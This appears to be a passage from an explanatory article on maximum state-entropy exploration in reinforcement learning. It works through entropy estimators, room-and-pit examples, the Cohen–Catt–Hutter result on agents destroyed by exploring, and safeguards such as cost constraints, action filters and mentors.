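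### Estimating entropy from nearby samples

For a robot with dozens of joints, a program can't count visits to every state. Mutti and colleagues instead estimate entropy from the distances between N sampled states:

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ ln(N V_i / k) + ln k − Ψ(k)

V_i is the volume of the sphere around sample i that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, and Ψ is the digamma function, which corrects a bias. Samples close together have small spheres, so they give a low estimate.

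The entropy estimate covers only the measurements that the designer includes. If the simulated ant lay on its back and waved its legs, it would appear almost motionless, because only its torso is measured. For the humanoid, Mutti and colleagues used 24 numbers, of which 17 were joint angles, so a humanoid that lay on the floor and moved its limbs could still appear varied. Suppose the numbers vary independently, and lying down cuts the ranges of the seven position and orientation numbers to a tenth. Entropy then falls by 7 ln 10, or 16.1 nats. The humanoid would recover all of this if each joint could move over a range 2.6 times as wide because it no longer had to balance. The humanoid in their experiment could get up again, so its behaviour doesn't show what would happen after a permanent fall.

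Other programs measure distances between learned features, which a neural network called an encoder computes from each observation. Li and colleagues warn that if the encoder changes during training, an agent could seem to visit many states "without taking any actions". A robot stuck in a pit would then earn reward because its encoder was still changing. Li and colleagues avoid this by freezing the encoder before exploration begins.

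The choice of features can also partly answer Kiefer. One encoder that Burda and colleagues tested learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Its features should therefore represent mainly what the agent controls, and leave out most of the static from a broken camera or the movement of pieces in the wind. But Burda and colleagues point out that such features may also omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

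Mutti and colleagues pool the samples from all the runs in a batch, so robots stuck in different places can raise the entropy estimate. Pooling R runs can add at most ln R nats to the average within-run entropy. Suppose each robot stops at a random spot in a 10 × 10 metre hall, and its position readings vary only within a square centimetre. Measured in metres, its within-run entropy is about −9.2 nats, compared with 4.6 for a robot that tours the hall evenly. Pooling 100 runs raises the stuck robots' entropy to at most −4.6 nats, and matching the touring robot would take about a million runs. If the designer instead divided the hall into 100 one-metre cells, 100 stuck robots could match the touring robot. Coarse measurements therefore make it much easier for trapped robots to appear varied.

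Li and colleagues use separate rewards for variety within a run and across runs. The first depends on the entropy of the states in each run. The second is the logarithm of 1 plus the distance from the current state to its nearest neighbours in a memory of earlier states. Because of the added 1, this reward is never negative, and it is zero when the current state exactly matches those neighbours. But in the robot experiments, the program updated the memory only every 500,000 steps, so a robot that lay still somewhere new would keep getting the same across-run reward until the next update.

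The within-run reward discourages lying still, because a run spent that way has low entropy. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in a 20 × 20 maze, where the agent returned to the start after every 700 steps. By the 300th run, agents trained only on the across-run reward often got stuck in dead ends near the start, while agents trained with the within-run reward reached the deepest parts of the maze.

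## Traps the agent does not yet know about

The arguments for built-in caution so far assume that whoever computes the policy knows which states are traps. But designers mostly want maximum state-entropy agents for unmapped environments, where the agent may have to enter a state to learn that it is a trap.

### One round of learning

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues turns the entropy objective into a series of ordinary planning problems. It keeps a mixture of policies, which begins with a single arbitrary one, and repeats four steps:

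1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the smoothed entropy, which measures how much the entropy would rise if the agent spent slightly more time there.
3. Find the policy that collects the most discounted reward, keeping these rewards fixed.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the older policies by 1 − η.

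With a smoothing constant σ, the reward for state s is

r(s) = −log(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ)

Without σ, a state that the agent had never visited would have an infinite reward.

Suppose σ = 0.001, and the first policy covers the room evenly and never enters the pit. Each room state then has a share of 1/99 and gives a reward of 3.59 per step. The pit has a share of zero and gives a reward of −log 0.001, or 6.91. At γ = 0.99, a policy that stays in the room gets a discounted average reward of 3.59 per step, while one that steps into the pit on its first move gets 6.87. The best policy for this round therefore goes straight to the pit and stays there.

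The pit's reward falls as the agent spends time there, but the planning step treats it as fixed because rewards change only between rounds. With η = 0.001, the new policy raises the pit's share to about 0.001, and its reward falls to 5.7. This is still higher than a room state's reward, so the next policy heads for the pit too. After about ten rounds, the pit's share and reward match those of a room state. By then, the mixture contains about ten policies that each trap the agent permanently.

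The agent draws one policy per run, so the mixture covers all 100 states evenly only across many runs, which requires many robots or a way to restart one. A robot that can't be restarted draws once, and has about a 1% chance of drawing a policy that sends it into the pit.

### Learning the map by falling

In the worked round, the planner had a map that showed how to reach the pit and that the agent would stay there. For worlds without a map, Hazan and colleagues use a planner that counts the outcomes of each action. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. Until then, it plans as if the state were "absorbing and maximally rewarding", meaning that the agent would be stuck there, as in a trap, but would keep receiving the highest possible reward. The agent therefore heads for unfamiliar states and, when it reaches one, takes the action it has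 tried least there.

This optimism makes sense when mistakes do little harm, because the agent either finds something valuable or learns that there is nothing there. But suppose that in the room-and-pit world, one action in every room state leads to the pit, and each run starts in a random room state. The planner can't treat a room state as known until the agent has fallen from it m times, so the agent has to fall at least 99m times before all 99 room states are known. That is 990 falls even if m is only 10. The proof uses a far larger m, more than 10¹⁴ for a discount factor of 0.99 and a planning tolerance of 0.1. Guarantees of this kind are usually very loose, and a practical program would use a much smaller number.

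Hazan and colleagues can allow so many falls because they assume the agent acts for some number of steps "and is then able to reset". The game-playing agents of Burda and colleagues also needed restarts, because they had to die to learn that dying was boring.

Without restarts, the agent stops learning once it falls into the pit. Suppose only one of the room's 396 actions (four in each of 99 states) leads to the pit, and the agent tries the actions in random order without repeating any. On average, it falls after about 200 tries. By then it has learned the effects of about half the actions, but it can never use that knowledge.

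A more careful agent might look for warnings before trying anything, but the entropy objective rewards this only if the warning helps the agent collect more entropy later. Viteri and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses once between READ, which reveals a hidden fact about the world, and NOISE, which leads to one of two other states at random. The agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, with actions and transitions weighted equally. Every optimal stationary policy chooses READ only a third of the time, because this makes the three possible outcomes equally likely. The agent cannot use the fact afterward, since every outcome is a trap. If the fact were the location of a pit that the agent could still avoid, a far-sighted agent would have more reason to read it.

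Agents rewarded directly for information are better at finding things out. For example, in the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues describe, every policy that maximises discounted information gain chooses the inspection mode. However, seeking information can also lead an agent to take fatal actions.

### Why an agent that must try everything gets destroyed

Many researchers want a guarantee that an agent will eventually act well in any environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent with this guarantee will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment is dangerous.

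The agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled so that the highest possible value is 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero with probability 1. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do there would be better.

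The theorem also assumes that the environment never restarts and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Under these assumptions, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself.

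The proof applies to an agent that keeps refusing to step into the pit. Its experience is consistent with a world identical to its own except that the next step into the pit leads to maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that world, the agent has to try the step. If it has already tried n times and survived, there is another possible world in which the next try leads to that reward. The agent must therefore keep trying as long as it can. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

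One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never test it safely.

Under a weaker guarantee, which only requires the average gap over time to shrink to zero, the agent's destruction still either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Cohen and colleagues tested three agents, each with one of these guarantees, in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information. The third uses Thompson sampling. It repeatedly picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that world were real. All three explored until they fell into traps.

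An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of trying the second action on the first step and continuing only if it gives a reward is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103, and another try would lower its expected reward. An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its beliefs may therefore stop exploring and never learn whether it was right.

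### Whether the theorem covers entropy maximisers

The theorem does not apply directly to a maximum state-entropy agent. It covers agents that collect rewards from the environment, whereas how much a visit to a state adds to entropy depends on where the agent spends the rest of its time. An entropy maximiser that already knows how its environment works doesn't need to learn anything, so it has no reason to try everything. Hazan and colleagues' learner has a guarantee for unknown environments, but the guarantee depends on restarts, which the theorem rules out.

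A similar argument does apply to an entropy maximiser with one endless run and no map. Suppose a designer wants it to come close to the highest within-run entropy still available in any finite world. The agent has visited 99 states and has one action left to try. In one possible world, this action leads to the pit. In another, it leads to 900 more states from which the agent can return, so the highest available entropy is 6.91 nats (log 999) instead of 4.60 (log 99). The agent can't tell which world it is in until it takes the action. It has to take the action to meet the designer's requirement in the second world, so it also takes it in the first, where it is then trapped forever.

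If outcomes can be random, one try can't show that the passage never opens, because it might open only once in a million tries. An agent that keeps trying will eventually fall, even if the action is rarely fatal.

The designer can remove the agent's need to keep exploring by telling it how many states there are. If the agent knows that the world has exactly 100 states and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.02 nats, visiting 99 of them equally often is good enough, since the last one could add only about 0.01 nats. This corresponds to the "heaven" that Cohen and colleagues exclude, in which an agent can stop exploring because nothing much better is possible. In an unmapped world, however, the designer usually doesn't know the number of states.

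### Tests with hazards

Experiments on state entropy have included hazards, but mostly ones that cost something without trapping the agent. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, used five simulated environments:

- a flat area with a hazard in the middle
- a car in a valley that should not go too far left
- a pole on a cart that should stay within a certain region
- a point robot that should avoid a vase and several hazards
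- a car robot that should avoid the wrong button, fixed hazards and moving obstacles.

Each unsafe step cost 1, and a policy counted as safe if its expected total cost over a run stayed below a limit.

Yang and Spaan trained unconstrained baseline agents with the state-entropy method of Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, which ignores the costs. These agents explored strongly in all five environments but exceeded the safety limits. In the three simplest environments, maps of the final policies show that the agents covered both safe and unsafe areas. Yang and Spaan plot the entropies and costs as curves but do not state violation rates.

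In the last two environments, the trained explorers also guided other agents that were learning a task. The unconstrained explorer had learned how to get around but not what to avoid, so the agents it guided soon earned high rewards without being clearly safer than agents that learned from scratch.

More recently, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, ran a similar comparison in FrozenLake, a grid world with four holes in the centre. They maximised the entropy of state–action pairs and assigned a cost of 50 to each hole. The unconstrained agent ignored this cost, and they conclude from a map of its visits that simply maximising entropy "is not safe". They too plot its violations but do not state a rate. An agent trained to respect the cost avoided the holes and had only slightly lower entropy. This fits the room-and-pit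 world, where avoiding one state in 100 lowers the maximum entropy by only 0.01 nats.

These results support the view that a maximum state-entropy agent does not avoid damage that leaves it free to move, but they are much weaker evidence about traps. The hazards in Yang and Spaan's environments add costs, and nothing in their description suggests that an agent gets stuck in them. Wolf and colleagues mention only one place in FrozenLake that ends a run, the bottom-right corner. The agents spent almost no counted time there, but this does not show that they avoided it, because a run stops as soon as the agent arrives and the counted time would be tiny however often they went there.

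No published experiment seems to vary the horizon or the discount factor of a state-entropy maximiser and count how often it enters a trap. The closest is a cliff world in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), but its agents have ordinary rewards. They get 20 for reaching a goal and lose 10 for falling off the cliff, which ends the run. One move in ten goes in a different, random direction. Agents with a low discount factor kept away from the cliff, while those with a higher one risked falling to reach the goal.

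For a state-entropy maximiser with a map, the room-and-pit calculation gives the opposite relationship, with later falls at higher γ. An agent using the best constant leak rate should fall after 891 steps on average at γ = 0.9, 9,801 at γ = 0.99 and 98,901 at γ = 0.999. An experimenter could test this in a small grid world with one permanent trap. Running it with and without a map would also show how many falls come from the objective and how many from learning.

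### What a map or a belief restores

A designer can show the agent where the traps are by giving it an accurate map, or a simulator in which falling into a trap does no harm. The agent will then be only as cautious as maximizing state entropy requires.

Knowing where a trap is can even increase the danger. An agent that knows about the pit and maximises within-run entropy over 1,000 steps enters the pit after 990 steps in every run. If it had never found the pit and had stopped exploring, it would have stayed in the room.

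Mistakes in a simulator can also be dangerous. Suppose the simulator lifts the robot out of the pit after ten steps, but nobody would in reality. A robot trained in this simulator to maximise long-run entropy would step into the real pit after 990 steps on average and never get out.

If the designer does not know where the traps are, a rough estimate of how common they are can still help. Suppose the agent has toured the room of 99 states and finds an untried door. It believes that the door leads to a pit with probability p, and otherwise to m new states from which it can return. Over one endless run, trying the door raises the expected within-run entropy if

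(1 − p) log(99 + m) > log 99

The table gives the highest risk at which trying the door is worthwhile.

| New states if the door is safe | Highest acceptable risk of a pit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 99 | 13% |
| 900 | 33% |

Entropy therefore makes the agent cautious about unknown traps when there is little to gain. But the agent would accept a risk of almost one in three to reach a large enough region. The result also depends on the agent's value for p. If its designer assumed there were no traps, p would be zero and the agent would try every door.

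Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety rule also depends on the agent's belief about which world it is in. If the rule required a 95% probability of getting home, it would reject the gambles in the last two rows at the risks shown. But if the belief is wrong, the rule can accept unsafe policies. Moldovan and Abbeel note that if the agent is certain it can get from any state to any other, every policy counts as safe.

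Another way to supply knowledge is a rule about individual actions. In *Guardian* (2025), an external function marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, and the agent maximises reward and action entropy using only the permitted actions. Such a rule would also work for state entropy. If it forbade every step into the pit, an agent with any horizon or discount factor could do no better than to cover the room evenly. But whoever writes the rule has to know where the danger is. If a robot can slide down a slope into a pit, the rule must forbid the step onto the slope, because once the robot reaches the edge, every action leads into the pit.

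These safeguards also have to work from the beginning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) says that safe exploration requires "all intermediate policies" to be safe, as well as the final one. It also assumes that nobody can stop a run just before an accident. The learner of Hazan and colleagues does not keep its intermediate policies safe. Its final mixture sends about one run in 100 into the pit, but the agent may have to fall hundreds of times before it learns that mixture.

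### Learning from a mentor

Someone may be able to show an agent how to move around safely even when nobody can write down where the traps are. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from watching a mentor, it lets the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise, it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

There is a proof that the probability of Mentee handing over to its mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a test on a grid of traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three agents that explored alone. But the proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee will survive, because it could still misjudge an unfamiliar action and choose it for the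 expected reward.

This danger is greater for an entropy maximiser, because its reward is higher for states the mentor never visits. Suppose a designer records a careful mentor who covers the room evenly, and uses the mentor's policy as the first policy in Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. With σ = 0.001, the first round is the same as the one worked out above. The reward for the pit is 6.91 because the mentor has always avoided it, so the next policy goes straight to the pit.

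Demonstrations therefore have to limit what the agent does as well as give it a place to start. Cohen and colleagues mention a method by Kosoy in which the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, so the agent won't step into the pit if the mentor never does.

Wolf and colleagues use a softer limit, requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's state–action distribution and that of a reference policy to stay below a budget. They tested this on a point moving in a plane, with a reference policy that always headed for the centre. As they raised the budget, the agent covered the plane more evenly.

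Whether this limit keeps the agent out of a trap depends on the estimate of the reference distribution. If the reference policy spends a share q of its time in the pit and the agent spends a share x, the pit adds x ln(x/q) to the divergence. When q is zero, any time in the pit makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit allows it. But if q is estimated at one in a million, spending 1% of the time in the pit adds only 0.09, while the limits in the experiment were 2, 20 and 200. Wolf and colleagues estimated the reference distribution with a mixture of 16 bell curves, which gives every position some probability, so their limit would not completely rule out a trap. An estimate that gave zero probability to every state the mentor had never visited would rule out an unvisited trap, but it would also forbid every harmless unvisited state.
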